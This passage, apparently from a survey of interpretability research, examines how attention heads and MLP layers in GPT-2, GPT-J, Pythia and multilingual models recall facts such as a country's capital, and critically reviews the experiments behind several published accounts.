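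The real model's predictions contain traces of this process. After the Eiffel Tower prompt, France ranked first. Belgium, which fits the relation but not the subject, ranked second, and Paris, which is linked to the tower but is not a country, ranked third. Paris may rank high partly because it is closely associated with France, so predictions with a weaker link to the answer are better evidence. For example, "computer science" ranked 14th in the whole vocabulary when the prompt asked for Alan Turing's university.

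Chughtai and colleagues also cut the direct path from each group of components to the output and measured the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. The table shows some of their results as typical probabilities, calculated as e^(−average loss).

| Direct path removed | Country of a landmark | Sport of an athlete | University of a scientist | League of an athlete |
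|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 51% | 54% | 21% |
| Subject heads | 17% | 45% | 24% | 1.4% |
| Relation heads | 1.6% | 9% | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Mixed heads | 9% | 5% | 33% | 1.1% |
| MLPs | 21% | 1.9% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

Removing the MLPs greatly lowered the probability of the correct answer, even though their summed output favours no particular subject's answer. This probability is relative to all other words, including those outside the category, so it doesn't measure how often the model would have confused one country with another.

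### Where the subject still matters

A summed output can hide retrieval in its parts. If the MLP in one layer adds three points to the score of France alone and a later layer subtracts them, the sum shows no preference for France. In Llama-7B, Yu and Ananiadou found contributions that nearly cancelled in this way. Chughtai and colleagues did not examine individual neurons or explain how the MLPs come to promote a category. They suggest that the MLPs may use the relation directly or build on the output of relation heads.

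Direct logit attribution misses indirect effects, so Chughtai and colleagues tested for them by swapping the MLP outputs at the prediction position between prompts with the same relation but different subjects. If these outputs carried necessary information about the subject, the swap should have harmed the answer, but for sports it did not on average. For some other relations, the MLPs had a significant indirect effect that depended on the subject. The researchers did not explain this effect. The MLPs might help to retrieve the fact, or they might only help later heads find the subject.

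The heads are less neatly divided than the three groups suggest. On the Colosseum prompt, one mixed head favoured "Italy" even in the part of its output that came from the relation's tokens, because information about the Colosseum had already reached words such as "country", where the head could pick it up. When Chughtai and colleagues stopped the earlier relation tokens from attending to the subject, Italy dropped from first to 16th place in that part. But the correct country stayed first when they made the same change for the Eiffel Tower and the Taj Mahal.

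The larger Pythia-6.9B shows more of this. One of its relation heads raised "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham, although it attended only to the relation. When attention from the relation to the subject was blocked, the head raised the same sports for every player. Chughtai and colleagues infer that larger models may use more sophisticated mechanisms, so the independence they found in Pythia-2.8B may not extend to models of today's size.

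The dataset is also small, with 106 handwritten prompts for 10 relations. Chughtai and colleagues restricted it mostly to facts with clear categories of answers, such as sports, countries and cities, and kept a prompt if the correct answer ranked in the model's top ten. These choices make it easier to find components that promote a category. Promoting a whole category may contribute less for facts such as a person's date of birth or a company's chief executive, whose answers do not come from a short list of common words. However, the researchers found all three types of head in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, so the division is less likely to be peculiar to one model.

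### Reading the relation from attention and MLPs

If components at the prediction position serve whole relations, their outputs should indicate which relation a prompt expresses. Popovič and Färber tested this in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model a sentence with the subject and attribute blanked out and asked it to fill in the blanks. They recorded the model's internal states just before it wrote the attribute, and trained a linear classifier, or probe, to recognise the relation from these states.

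Popovič and Färber gave the probes either the separate contribution of each attention head or what these contributions became at the MLP's neurons. For comparison, they also used the undivided states and the part of each head's contribution that came from the subject's last token. They selected 3,000 features per relation by average precision, as Liu and colleagues had done. The ranges are across the four models.

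| Input to the probe | 5 relations, 5 examples each | 5 relations, 1 example each | 10 relations, 5 examples each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, by head | 90–91% | 38–43% | 81–85% |
| The same, inside the MLP | 88–91% | 38–40% | 83–86% |
| Undivided attention state | 75–87% | 59–66% | 64–74% |
| Undivided MLP state | 80–86% | 38–71% | 71–78% |
| Attention to the subject only, by head | 65% | 28–29% | 53–54% |

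With five relations and five examples of each, probes on attention contributions worked best, slightly ahead of probes on the same contributions inside the MLP. With ten relations, the MLP features were slightly better. Because these features come from the attention contributions, their accuracy doesn't show that the MLP itself adds information about the relation. Probes that could use only what heads read at the subject did much worse, so most of the relation signal comes from other words.

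With a single example of each relation, the undivided attention state did much better than the separate heads. This may be due to how features were selected. With one relevant example and four others, one in five useless features ranks the relevant example first by chance and gets a perfect score.

In a harder test with all 16 relations in the dataset, F1 scores differed widely between relations. The 8B model scored 99% for a star's constellation, 91% for a singer's voice type, 48% for "child", 47% for "mother" and 41% for "spouse". Relations were easier to recognise when they had few possible answers, or when their subject and attribute are rarely related in any other way.

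These scores suggest that the probe may partly be detecting what kind of word comes next. "Child", "mother" and "spouse" all require a person's name. A probe that detected only that the answer was a person, and picked among these three relations at random, would be right about a third of the time, and the actual scores are not much higher. Answers that are constellations or voice types each have a category of their own. Popovič and Färber offer other explanations, such as overlap between the relations' representations in the residual stream, and their correlations can't distinguish between these possibilities. A probe also shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it to answer.

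### How far a category narrows the answer

Narrowing the answer to a category is a substantial part of predicting it. Suppose a model has 50,000 tokens to choose from, all equally likely at first, and 200 of them stand for countries. Getting from 50,000 tokens to 200 means halving the options about eight times. Getting from 200 countries to France takes between seven and eight more halvings. A component that stores no information about the Eiffel Tower can therefore do about half of this narrowing, and without it the model may give the wrong kind of answer.

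But only the later halvings depend on the fact. A component that raises all countries equally could stay unchanged even if every landmark moved to a different country. The information that separates France from Italy has to come from something that varies with the subject. In the additive account, subject heads and mixed heads supply most of this information, from attributes that earlier layers wrote at the subject.

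This also limits what the suppression experiments can show. When Liu and colleagues switch off the neurons for landmarks' countries, the model may lose the link between a landmark and its country, or it may keep the link but fail to produce a country. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these failures, but the wrong answers would help. "Italy" after the Eiffel Tower prompt would suggest that the model had lost the specific fact, while "Paris" would suggest that it had lost the information that the prompt asks for a country.

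Promoting a category at the prediction position uses the relation and ignores the subject, so it is not query-dependent retrieval. An individual MLP layer could still map the subject to its attribute while the other MLPs promote the category.

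## MLPs that turn the subject into the answer

Some part of the model has to combine the relation with the subject to produce "Warsaw" and not just any capital. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) presents evidence that MLPs do this at the prediction position. Merullo et al. found that the country's name often appears there first and that an MLP then replaces it with the capital.

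### From "Poland" to "Warsaw"

The main experiments use GPT2-Medium, which has 24 layers, numbered from 0. Each prompt contains an answered question followed by an unanswered one, such as the capital of Somalia (answered with Mogadishu) and then the capital of Poland. After every layer, Merullo and colleagues decoded the residual stream at the last token with the logit lens. Up to layer 11, the decoded words made no sense. "Poland" was the top word after layers 15 to 18, and "Warsaw" was the top word from layer 19 to the end.

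They compare this to computing a function. The model first brings in the argument, Poland, then applies something like "get_capital" to it, a step they call function application. In layer 19, the state still decoded as "Poland" after the attention block added its output, and as "Warsaw" after the MLP added its own.

On average, the same order of events appeared in other GPT-2 models, GPT-J and BLOOM (176 billion parameters). The switch came roughly two-thirds of the way through the network in each model. These averages cover only prompts that the models answered correctly.

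The model may have retrieved the capital before layer 19, since "Warsaw" could have ranked just below "Poland" for several layers. Also, the relation comes before the subject in these prompts, so an MLP at the word "Poland" could already have started the lookup.

### The same vector in nonsense text

If the MLP in layer 19 had written only the fact about Poland, its output would not help the model name the capitals of other countries. To test this, Merullo and colleagues recorded the vector the MLP added on a single question about a capital. They then inserted that vector while the model processed text such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", which leads the model to predict "China" but contains nothing about capitals.

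The vector raised "Beijing" to the top. The table shows the results for all countries and for three other tasks.

| Task | Average rank of the right word | Right word comes first | No real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries | about 10th → 3rd | 21.3% | about 37% |
| Capitals of US states | about 17th → 4th | not given | about 20% |
| Capitalising a word | about 5th before | 53.5% | about 4% |
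| Past tense of regular verbs | about 7th → 3rd | 7.8% | about 19% |

The capitals of US states are an especially good test, because the vector came from a question about a country. But Merullo and colleagues calculated these averages from reciprocal ranks, so a few high ranks dominate them. If the right word ranked 5th for half the countries and 1,000th for the other half, this method would give an average rank of about 10th.

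The intervention also replaced the MLP outputs in all of layers 18 to 23 with the vector, not just the output of one MLP. When Merullo and colleagues inserted the vector in only one layer, the capital rose in rank but did not reach the top. The improvement was about the same for any single layer from 18 onwards, which suggests that several MLPs normally add vectors that point in a similar direction.

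For capital cities, they compared the transplant with an ordinary run of the model. The upper MLPs might help to repeat "China" in an ordinary run, so removing them could raise "Beijing" no matter which vector replaced them. A comparison with a random vector would have ruled this out. They ran a similar check on a task that requires capital letters, and there the vector's direction clearly mattered. With the upper third of the MLPs removed, accuracy was 4.5%. Adding the capitalising vector in their place raised it to 29.5%, while subtracting it lowered accuracy to zero.

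The vector also helped when the prompt had no worked example, raising accuracy on capitals from 5.6% to 33.0%. Without an example, GPT2-Medium tends to begin a full sentence with "The", so some of this gain could come from a general boost to city names over other words.

### Removing the upper MLPs

Merullo and colleagues also removed MLPs, starting from the top of the network. They compared tasks that require the model to recall the answer with tasks that let it copy the answer from the prompt. When the prompt stated that the capital of Poland is Warsaw, GPT2-Medium skipped the "Poland" phase, and "Warsaw" became the top word at layer 16.

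The most striking results are from BLOOM on a task where the prompt lists several coloured objects and asks for the colour of one. In the copying version, the worked example's answer is "silver", so the model should reply "brown". In the capitalised version, the example's answer is "Silver", so the model should reply "Brown". Removing 24 MLPs lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points in the copying version and by 73 points, to 1%, in the capitalised version.

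This shows that the upper MLPs matter for changing "brown" to "Brown", which doesn't require recalling a fact about the world. The results for capital cities are more relevant. Recall failed long before copying did in all six models tested, although the copying prompts were much easier because they stated the answer.

These experiments don't isolate the prediction position. The paper describes removing whole MLP sublayers, which would affect every token in the prompt, and replacing entire MLP layers in the transplant. In the last layer, only the MLP output at the final token can affect the next word. But in earlier layers, attention can carry an MLP's output from "Poland" to the final token. Removing an MLP only at the final token, and separately only at the subject, would show which position matters.

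### Relations and models without the switch

Merullo and colleagues found the switch from subject to answer only in one-to-one relations, in which each subject has its own answer. They also tested three relations in which subjects can share an answer: an animal and its kind, a person and their nationality, and a country and its official language. In all three, the subject's name hardly rose in the middle layers. GPT2-Medium still correctly answered 73% of the nationality questions and 71% of the language questions, so it must have recalled these facts without a visible switch.

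Even some one-to-one relations didn't show the pattern clearly, and it was mostly absent for plurals of nouns. Apart from capitals, all the one-to-one relations in the study concern spelling or grammar, so the evidence about facts comes from a single relation. The Eiffel Tower prompt is many-to-one, because many landmarks are in France, and the results give no reason to expect the switch there.

The transplant was also less successful in GPT-J. Capitalising worked very well, but the effect on capital cities was only weakly positive. Merullo and colleagues had to choose the vectors and layers by hand for GPT2-Medium, and suggest that the best settings differ between models. They also consider that GPT-J may solve these tasks in a less general way.

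### How the country gets there and what the MLP adds

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for the components behind each step. Their main experiments use GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, and 225 prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is", made by combining 15 wordings with 15 countries. The country became visible at the last token in layer 9, and the capital overtook it in layer 10.

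The two attention heads with the largest positive effect on the answer, head 8 in layer 9 and head 0 in layer 10, attended mostly to the country's name. The more they attended to it, the more strongly their output pointed towards the country's token, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.90. The head in layer 9 also did more than copy the name, because when Lv and colleagues applied its weights to a country's representation, capitals appeared among the top five words. Some capitals appeared even when they used the country's initial token vector, before any MLP had processed it.

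To find out what the MLPs contribute, Lv and colleagues approximated each MLP's output at the last token as a weighted sum:

MLP output ≈ b + Σ wₕ aₕ + w r

Here *aₕ* is the output of attention head *h* in the same layer, and *r* is the residual stream at the start of the layer. The weights are single numbers, so each one can only stretch, shrink or reverse a vector. The intercept *b* is a vector. Within a layer, the weights and intercept are the same for all countries and wordings.

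In layer 9, the head that carries the country has a weight of 0.08, the highest of the 13 weights. Lv and colleagues conclude that the MLP amplifies this head's output. The increase is only 8%, because the MLP adds 0.08 of the output to the full output already in the residual stream. The effect relative to the other heads is bigger, because most other weights are negative. For example, one head has a weight of −0.64, which leaves only 36% of its output.

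In layer 10, the intercept applies the function that maps the country to its capital. Lv and colleagues projected the intercept onto the plane of the country's and capital's output vectors, then compared it with the direction from the country's vector to the capital's. The cosine similarity was 0.946, compared with 0.361 for the MLP's full output. Decoded alone, the full output gave almost no probability to either the country or the capital, so direct logit attribution would miss this MLP's role.

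A similarity of 0.946 is less remarkable in a plane than in the model's full space, because a random direction in a plane would reach it about one time in ten. Lv and colleagues also report similarities of 0.661 in GPT-2 medium, 0.821 in GPT-2 large and between 0.77 and 0.88 in two versions of Llama-2 7B, which makes chance a less likely explanation. However, they chose layers near the point where the capital overtakes the country, and in GPT-2 medium they report checking every layer and finding the highest value there.

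The pattern did not hold in OPT-1.3B on a prompt about England's capital. The intercept in layer 20 pointed from "England" towards "not" (0.778) and hardly towards "London" (0.1). Lv and colleagues write that this MLP raised "London" as a side effect of lowering "England", but their table shows "London" falling from 4.17% to 3.21% and "England" rising. They acknowledge that each MLP needs its own analysis.

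Changing the prompt from "the capital of France is" to "France's capital is" lowered the country's typical probability after layer 9 from about 50% to 5%, and the top word was often "located". The intercept in layer 10 still pointed in almost the same direction, with a similarity of 0.944, so the MLP can add a similar push even when the country's name has a low probability.

In a second task, GPT-2 small had to name the developer of a product, such as Apple for the iPhone. The answer already appeared in layer 8, where the intercept had a similarity of 0.635. The layer 9 head that carries countries was inactive. The layer 10 head did carry the product's name, but it acts two layers after the answer appears, so some other component must have brought in enough information for the answer to appear in layer 8.

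Not every upper MLP makes the answer more likely. In GPT-2 small, the last layer's attention heads and MLP lowered the capital's probability, apparently to limit confident mistakes. Lv and colleagues restricted the heads' attention and subtracted the MLP's intercept, which together raised the probability from 5.53% to 25.93%. Merullo and colleagues tracked ranks, which can stay the same while the probability falls, so their measure would not reveal this drop.

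### What a shared vector can contain

A vector that works for every country cannot contain each country's capital. To see why, suppose the final score of a word *w* is the inner product of its output vector *u* with the residual stream *x*. Adding the vector *o* changes the difference between "Beijing" and "Warsaw" to

(u_Beijing − u_Warsaw) · x + (u_Beijing − u_Warsaw) · o

The second term is the same whether the prompt is about China or Poland. Only the first term can make Beijing win in one case and Warsaw in the other. The state *x* must therefore already favour the right capital over the other capitals. In these invented scores, the shared vector adds 3 to each city and subtracts 3 from each country:

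| | China | Beijing | Poland | Warsaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State for China | 10 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| After adding the vector | 7 | **10** | 1 | 5 |
| State for Poland | 4 | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| After adding the vector | 1 | 5 | 7 | **10** |

On this explanation, function application resembles the MLPs' effect of raising a whole category, but it also lowers the country's name. The pairing of China with Beijing must come from how the model represents China. It may be part of the initial token vectors, as in word2vec, a 2013 method that gives each word a fixed vector. In such vectors, the difference between Warsaw and Poland is often similar to that between Beijing and China. Earlier MLPs may also have added the capital at the subject, or an attention head may have supplied it, as the head in GPT-2's layer 9 seems to do.

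The ranks before the transplant fit this explanation. In nonsense text with no mention of capitals, the right capital already ranked about 10th on average among roughly 50,000 tokens, so the vector only had to raise it above a few others.

But the transplant put the right capital first for only 21.3% of countries, so part of what the MLP adds may depend on the subject. In a normal run on China, an MLP might add the shared vector plus something that favours Beijing, which the transplanted vector would lack. Merullo and colleagues' own explanation is that GPT2-Medium never learned the capitals of many rarely mentioned countries. The transplant is also less effective when a name consists of several tokens.

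If the vector from the question about Poland strongly promoted "Warsaw", the model should also give Warsaw as the capital of many other countries. Merullo and colleagues report that when the answer was wrong, the country's name usually remained the top prediction, and sometimes a seemingly random city appeared, such as Vienna for Armenia. They don't report how often the source country's capital came up.

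Lv and colleagues' approximation is a more direct test of whether an MLP adds something specific to each country. Its intercept is the same for every country, and its other terms only rescale what is already in the stream, so any new information about a particular country would have to be in the part of the MLP's output that the approximation leaves out. When Lv and colleagues replaced the real MLP outputs with the approximation, the average score of the right capital hardly changed (13.08 compared with 13.15).

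This suggests that the MLPs at the last token added little country-specific information, but all 15 countries are well known, and a stable score for the right capital doesn't show that its lead over other capitals stayed the same. The approximation may also be less exact than the reported error of 0.98% for layer 10 suggests. Lv and colleagues divided the square root of the mean squared error by the length of the whole output vector. If the mean is over the vector's 768 entries, as is usual, the missing part is √768 (about 28) times as long as the reported figure implies, or about 27% as long as the MLP's output. That is enough room for some country-specific information.

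A shared vector can also work by causing later layers to perform a task. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) added up the average outputs of a few attention heads (ten in GPT-J) on prompts with worked examples of a task. On prompts without examples, adding this "function vector" about a third of the way through the network raised average accuracy on six tasks, including naming capitals, from 5.5% to 57.5%.

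This vector had much less effect when added in late layers, so Todd and colleagues infer that it triggers later, non-linear computations. Simple addition can't explain one of their tasks, naming a word's opposite. If adding *o* turned "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot", adding it twice would change nothing, so *o* would be zero. When a function vector is added early, the weights of later MLPs could therefore contain the pairing of subject and answer. This is less likely for the transplant in GPT2-Medium, which replaced the outputs of all the MLPs from layer 18 onwards, so only the attention heads in those layers could still respond to the vector.

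### An MLP that stores every pair

Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) constructed a theoretical MLP that does contain the facts, as the starting point for their study of fine-tuning, *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*. Each subject, relation and attribute has a vector of length 1, at right angles to all the others. The MLP's input is the subject's vector plus the relation's vector, and each neuron squares its input instead of using ReLU.

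The construction assigns three neurons to each subject-attribute pair. The first neuron's key is the sum of the subject's vector and the vectors of all relations that link the subject to the attribute, and its output is the attribute. The second outputs the relation given the subject and the attribute, and the third outputs the subject given the relation and the attribute.

Suppose the input is "France" plus "capital of". Both parts match the neuron for France and Paris, so its activation is (1 + 1)² = 4. "Rome" gets 1 from the neuron for Italy and Rome, which matches only the relation, and 1 from the neuron for France and Rome, which matches only the subject. "Paris" therefore scores 4 and "Rome" scores 2.

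This calculation depends on each relation being one-to-one, as Huang and colleagues assume. If several subjects share an attribute, each adds a point to it. Under "official language", for example, a language shared by eight countries would get nine points even when the question is about a country with a different official language. If three countries shared the correct language, it would get only six points, so the model would choose the wrong one.

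A threshold solves this problem. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a construction in which each neuron belongs to one subject and one relation. The neuron becomes active only if both match exactly, and it then writes the attribute. Neuron A plays this role in the earlier example with "France" and "Italy". The MLP needs one such neuron for each subject–relation pair, even when several subjects share an attribute.

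A model can also store the pairs without giving each one its own neuron. In an associative memory, a weight matrix is a sum of products of keys and outputs:

W = Σᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ

Multiplying *W* by key *kⱼ* gives *vⱼ* plus a small contribution from every other pair whose key isn't quite at right angles to *kⱼ*. As long as these contributions stay small, the correct output has the highest score. Ravfogel and colleagues cite *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, in which Nichani, Lee and Bietti prove that a one-layer transformer with fixed random token vectors can store all the facts with a number of parameters nearly proportional to the number of subject–relation pairs. Those parameters can be in the attention block or in the MLP. A search for single knowledge neurons could miss facts stored in this way.

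### An MLP that selects an attribute

In their main construction, Ravfogel and colleagues store the facts in the subjects' vectors instead. The vector for France is divided into blocks, one for its capital, one for its language and so on, and each block holds a code of +1s and −1s. Attention adds the subject's vector to the relation's, and the MLP passes on only the block for that relation.

To do this, the MLP calculates a number *f* for each block. It is zero if the block belongs to the requested relation and at least 2 otherwise. For an entry *v* in the block, the MLP then computes

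ReLU(v − f) − ReLU(−v − f)

If *f* is zero, the result is *v*. If *f* is 2 or more, both expressions in brackets are negative and the result is zero. When the question is about France's capital, the block with the code for Paris passes through unchanged and the block with the code for French becomes zero. The same MLP would work for any other facts, because none of its weights depend on what France's capital is.

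With *N* subjects and *R* relations, the subject vectors need 6*R* log₂ *N* + 1 entries, and the MLP needs on the order of *R* log *N* neurons. The table compares the constructions for 1,000 subjects, 10 relations and 200 attributes.

| Construction | Neurons | Length of each token's vector | Where the facts are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three neurons per subject–attribute pair | 600,000 | at least 1,210 | MLP |
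| One neuron per subject–relation pair | about 10,000 | 20 | MLP |
| Selecting from the subject | about 1,200 in each of two hidden layers | about 600 | subject vectors |

Storing the facts doesn't have to take 600,000 neurons. Two-thirds of those neurons serve the reverse lookups, and at most 10,000 of the 200,000 subject-attribute pairs correspond to a fact, because there are only 10,000 questions to answer. The numbers for the first and last rows come from extending constructions that assume as many attributes as subjects. With only 200 attributes, the first construction could give wrong answers, while the selecting MLP could use shorter codes and would need about 920 neurons per hidden layer.

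These numbers describe what someone could build by hand, not measurements of a language model. They also don't show that selecting takes less memory overall, because any method has to record which of 200 attributes answers each of the 10,000 questions. That takes at least 76,000 bits if the facts follow no pattern. Selecting moves this information from the MLP to the subjects' vectors, which have about 600,000 entries in total in this example.

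### Which solution training finds

Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects to see which solution they would learn. When training could change the subjects' vectors, the models learned up to 16 relations perfectly with vectors of 128 entries. When the vectors stayed at their random starting values, the models needed vectors of at least 512 entries to learn 16 relations.

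They then froze the MLP, made up new facts and calculated new subject vectors to encode them. The models answered questions about the new facts with substantial accuracy and no further training. An MLP that stored the old facts could not have done this. When Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the test on models trained with fixed random vectors, accuracy on the new facts was close to chance. Models can therefore learn either solution, depending on whether they can organise their subject vectors.

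The two kinds of model also made different mistakes when their vectors were too short. With learned vectors of 24 to 48 entries, 78% to 84% of the errors gave the same subject's attribute for a different relation, such as answering "Paris" when asked for the Eiffel Tower's country. Only 0.37% of random wrong answers would be of this kind. A model with fixed vectors made this mistake in 39% of its errors, compared with 84% for a model with learned vectors and similar overall accuracy. Such errors therefore fit selection better, but models that store facts in their weights also make them.

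Real language models have many layers, and their facts follow patterns that random facts don't. But Ravfogel and colleagues found that linear probes can often read attributes from a real model's state at the subject. Selection requires this, although an MLP may not use the information.

An experiment at the prediction position can easily fail to distinguish an MLP that stores a fact from one that selects it from the subject's vector. Suppose an MLP's output favours "Paris" only when the input contains both France and "capital of". This would rule out a single shared vector, but the MLP could still be storing or selecting. Copying its output into a run about Italy would make the answer "Paris" in both cases. To separate them, researchers would have to change the capital encoded in France's vector without changing the MLP, as in the transfer test. A selecting MLP would give the new capital,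 while one that recognises France and retrieves its stored capital would still give "Paris".

A model can select the attribute without an MLP. In another version of the construction, Ravfogel and colleagues use one attention head for each relation. If the question is about a capital, the head for capitals reads the matching block from the subject's vector and carries the answer to the prediction position, while the other heads contribute nothing.

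## Whether attention or the MLPs deliver the answer

The experiments on capitals suggest that an MLP at the prediction position turns the subject into the answer. In their 2023 study of factual recall, Geva and colleagues argue instead that attention usually brings the answer itself to the prediction position, and that the MLPs most important for recall act much earlier, at the subject.

They studied GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and GPT-J, which has 28. For each model they used a random sample of CounterFact prompts that it answered correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J. The prompts covered many kinds of relation, as in "Beats Music is owned by" and "The headquarter of WWE is in".

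### Blocking attention to the subject and the relation

Attention knockout stops one position from attending to another by setting the attention weight between them to zero, as the causal mask does for later positions. Geva and colleagues applied it to the last token across a window of neighbouring layers (nine in GPT-2 XL, five in GPT-J). They moved the window through the network and measured how far the answer's probability fell.

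Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this drop came in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the prompt's last token before information about the subject does. Most of the information about the subject comes from the subject's own last token. In GPT-2 XL, blocking the subject's other tokens usually did no harm as long as that one was left unblocked.

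Part of these losses is unrelated to facts, because both models depend on attention to the first token of the prompt, whatever word it is. When the first token was left unblocked, the loss from blocking attention to the rest of the subject was at most 40%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the loss from blocking the relation shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. Information from the relation still reached the prediction position before information from the subject.

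The appendix repeats the test separately for prompts that begin with the subject and prompts that don't. Subject information reached the last token in the same range of layers in both groups. Blocking the relation did more damage, and across more layers, when the relation came first, which Geva and colleagues attribute to the special role of the first token. In relation-first prompts, an MLP at the subject could already combine the subject with the relation. The similar timing gives no sign that the answer is sent on earlier in these prompts, but an MLP may still look it up at the subject.

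Knockout shows when information moves but not what it is. The probability of "France" would fall whether attention carried the tower's identity, a set of its attributes or the country itself.

### Extraction events

To find out what attention delivers, Geva and colleagues decoded its output at the last token in every layer. Let *p* be the model's final probabilities, *a* the attention block's output in one layer, and *E* the matrix that converts a vector into vocabulary scores. They compare two tokens:

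t* = argmax(p), t′ = argmax(E a)

A layer has an extraction event if the top token of its attention output alone matches the model's answer. The same test applies to an MLP, using its output instead of the attention output. The extraction rate is the share of prompts with an extraction event in at least one layer.

| Output decoded | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Attention, without access to the subject | 30.2% | 27.8% |
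| Attention, with access to the subject only | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| Attention, with access to the subject's last token and the final token only | 44.4% | 34.8% |
| MLPs | 31.3% | 41.0% |

Attention events were more common than MLP events and more often repeated across layers. In GPT-2 XL, attention had an event in 2.15 layers per prompt on average, compared with 0.38 for the MLPs. The attention events occurred in the layers where blocking the subject did the most damage, which suggests that the information arriving from the subject is often the answer.

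Without access to the subject, attention still produced the answer for about three prompts in ten. Some of these answers may be guesses from the relation alone. Others may have come through words between the subject and the end of the prompt, such as "country" in the Eiffel Tower prompt, which can carry information about the subject.

Attention does more than copy the subject's most prominent attribute. When Geva and colleagues decoded the subject's state at extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average, but it ranked first in the attention output. A few very low ranks could dominate that average, but the heads still seem to select an attribute, or even to supply it. In 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of a single head linked one of the subject's tokens to the answer. For example, one head maps "iPod" to "Apple". These links were spread over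 150 heads in GPT-2 XL. Attention weights may therefore store some of the facts that other researchers look for in MLPs.

The heads also need the earlier layers to have processed the subject. When Geva and colleagues made attention read an early version of the subject's state, the extraction rate fell by up to 50%. They conclude that recall has three steps: early MLPs add many attributes at the subject, the relation reaches the last token, and attention uses the relation to extract the right attribute. But the experiment doesn't show that the early state lacked the attribute. A name such as "Beats Music" has several tokens, and a head that stores the link to Apple would also fail if earlier layers had not yet processed those tokens as one name.

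### What an extraction event leaves out

An MLP can supply the decisive information without having an extraction event. Suppose its output adds 2 to the logit of "France", nothing to "Italy" and 2.1 to "the". The MLP separates France from Italy, but no extraction event is counted because its top token is "the". Attention can be missed in the same way, since its output might favour "Paris" slightly over "France".

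An MLP can also have an event without using any information about the subject. For example, an MLP that puts "English" first for every prompt that asks for a language has an event whenever the answer is English. CounterFact includes relations with only a few common answers, so some of the 31.3% may be of this kind.

A third problem is that once attention has written "France" into the stream, a later MLP may simply strengthen it. Geva and colleagues report that in GPT-2 XL, attention had already extracted the answer in 17.4% of cases and never extracted it in another 10.2%.

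The wording suggests that these figures are shares of the prompts with an MLP event, in which case repetition could explain at most 17.4% of those prompts. But the figures may be shares of all prompts. They would then account for 27.6 of the 31.3 percentage points, and the MLPs would have come first in the remaining 3.7%. Repetition could then explain at most 56% of the prompts with an MLP event.

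If the figures are shares of all prompts, the MLPs had an event in 32% of the prompts where attention had none and in 31% of those where it had one. If MLPs mostly repeated what attention had delivered, their events should be more common when attention had extracted the answer. GPT-J provides similar evidence. Its attention and MLP in the same layer run in parallel, so the MLP doesn't receive that attention output, yet its MLPs had a higher extraction rate than those of GPT-2 XL. GPT-J's MLPs could still repeat answers from earlier layers.

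### Extraction in multilingual models

Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Models Remember?*, applied the extraction test to XGLM, a 7.5-billion-parameter GPT-type model trained on 30 languages. After they left out languages in which the model knew almost nothing, the number of correctly answered prompts ranged from 1,812 in English to 116 in Korean. Across languages, the MLPs were at least as prominent as attention, with a higher peak in layer 25. In English alone, attention had the higher extraction rate, as in GPT-2 XL.

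To check whether the MLPs were just repeating what attention had delivered, Fierro and colleagues counted the events in which an MLP produced the answer and the attention block immediately before it had not. The pattern across layers was similar, so the MLPs were not simply repeating that block's output. The results are plotted by layer, with no overall percentage. An earlier attention block could still have delivered the answer, or raised it to second place. After adding EuroLLM, another multilingual model, they conclude that late MLPs and attention both contribute to extraction in multilingual models.

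The result was different for mT5, in which an encoder processes the prompt and a separate decoder generates the answer. Most extraction came from cross-attention, the blocks through which the decoder receives the encoder's output. But in Hebrew, Persian, Korean and Russian, the MLPs had similar or higher extraction rates.

Translation could explain why MLPs are more prominent outside English. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3.2-3B on facts in six languages. When the model correctly answered a Japanese prompt, the English answer was on average the top word at layer 21 of 28, and the Japanese answer overtook it only in the last layers. In activation patching experiments, restoring a late MLP recovered 9.8% of the lost probability on average, compared with 2.7% for late attention. That comparison may favour MLPs, because the paper counts both single attention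 heads and whole MLP blocks as components.

The extraction test compares each output with the model's final answer, so it can miss a fact that attention delivers in another language. If attention delivers "Buddhism" and an MLP then converts it into the Japanese word, the test records an event for the MLP but none for attention. Counting the English word as a match too would show how often this happens.

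Fierro and colleagues present evidence that the language is settled before extraction. They copied the last token's state from an English prompt, such as "France's capital is", into a prompt about another country in another language, such as "La capital de Alemania es". When the state came from certain layers, the patched model often named the second country's capital, but in English. With Russian prompts, XGLM named the second country's capital in English in 51% of cases and the first country's capital in Russian in 2%. Information about the output language had thus reached the last token before the answer did. This doesn't rule out translation, because late MLPs could use that information to convert an English answer into the output language.

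They also tested whether extraction events mark when the answer becomes available. They copied the last token's state from "The capital of France is" into the run for "The language spoken in Germany is". A state from the middle layers made the model answer "Berlin", so it contained the relation but not yet the subject. A state from later layers made it answer "Paris". The change came around the layers where the extraction rate for English peaks.

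This is evidence against a long delay between the subject reaching the last token and the lookup. If the identity of France had been present at the last token many layers before the lookup, copying the state from a layer well before the peak would have produced "Paris", because the later MLPs could have completed the lookup in the new run. But attention and MLPs alternate within the peak layers, so the experiment can't show which of them retrieves the capital.

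### Evidence from newer models

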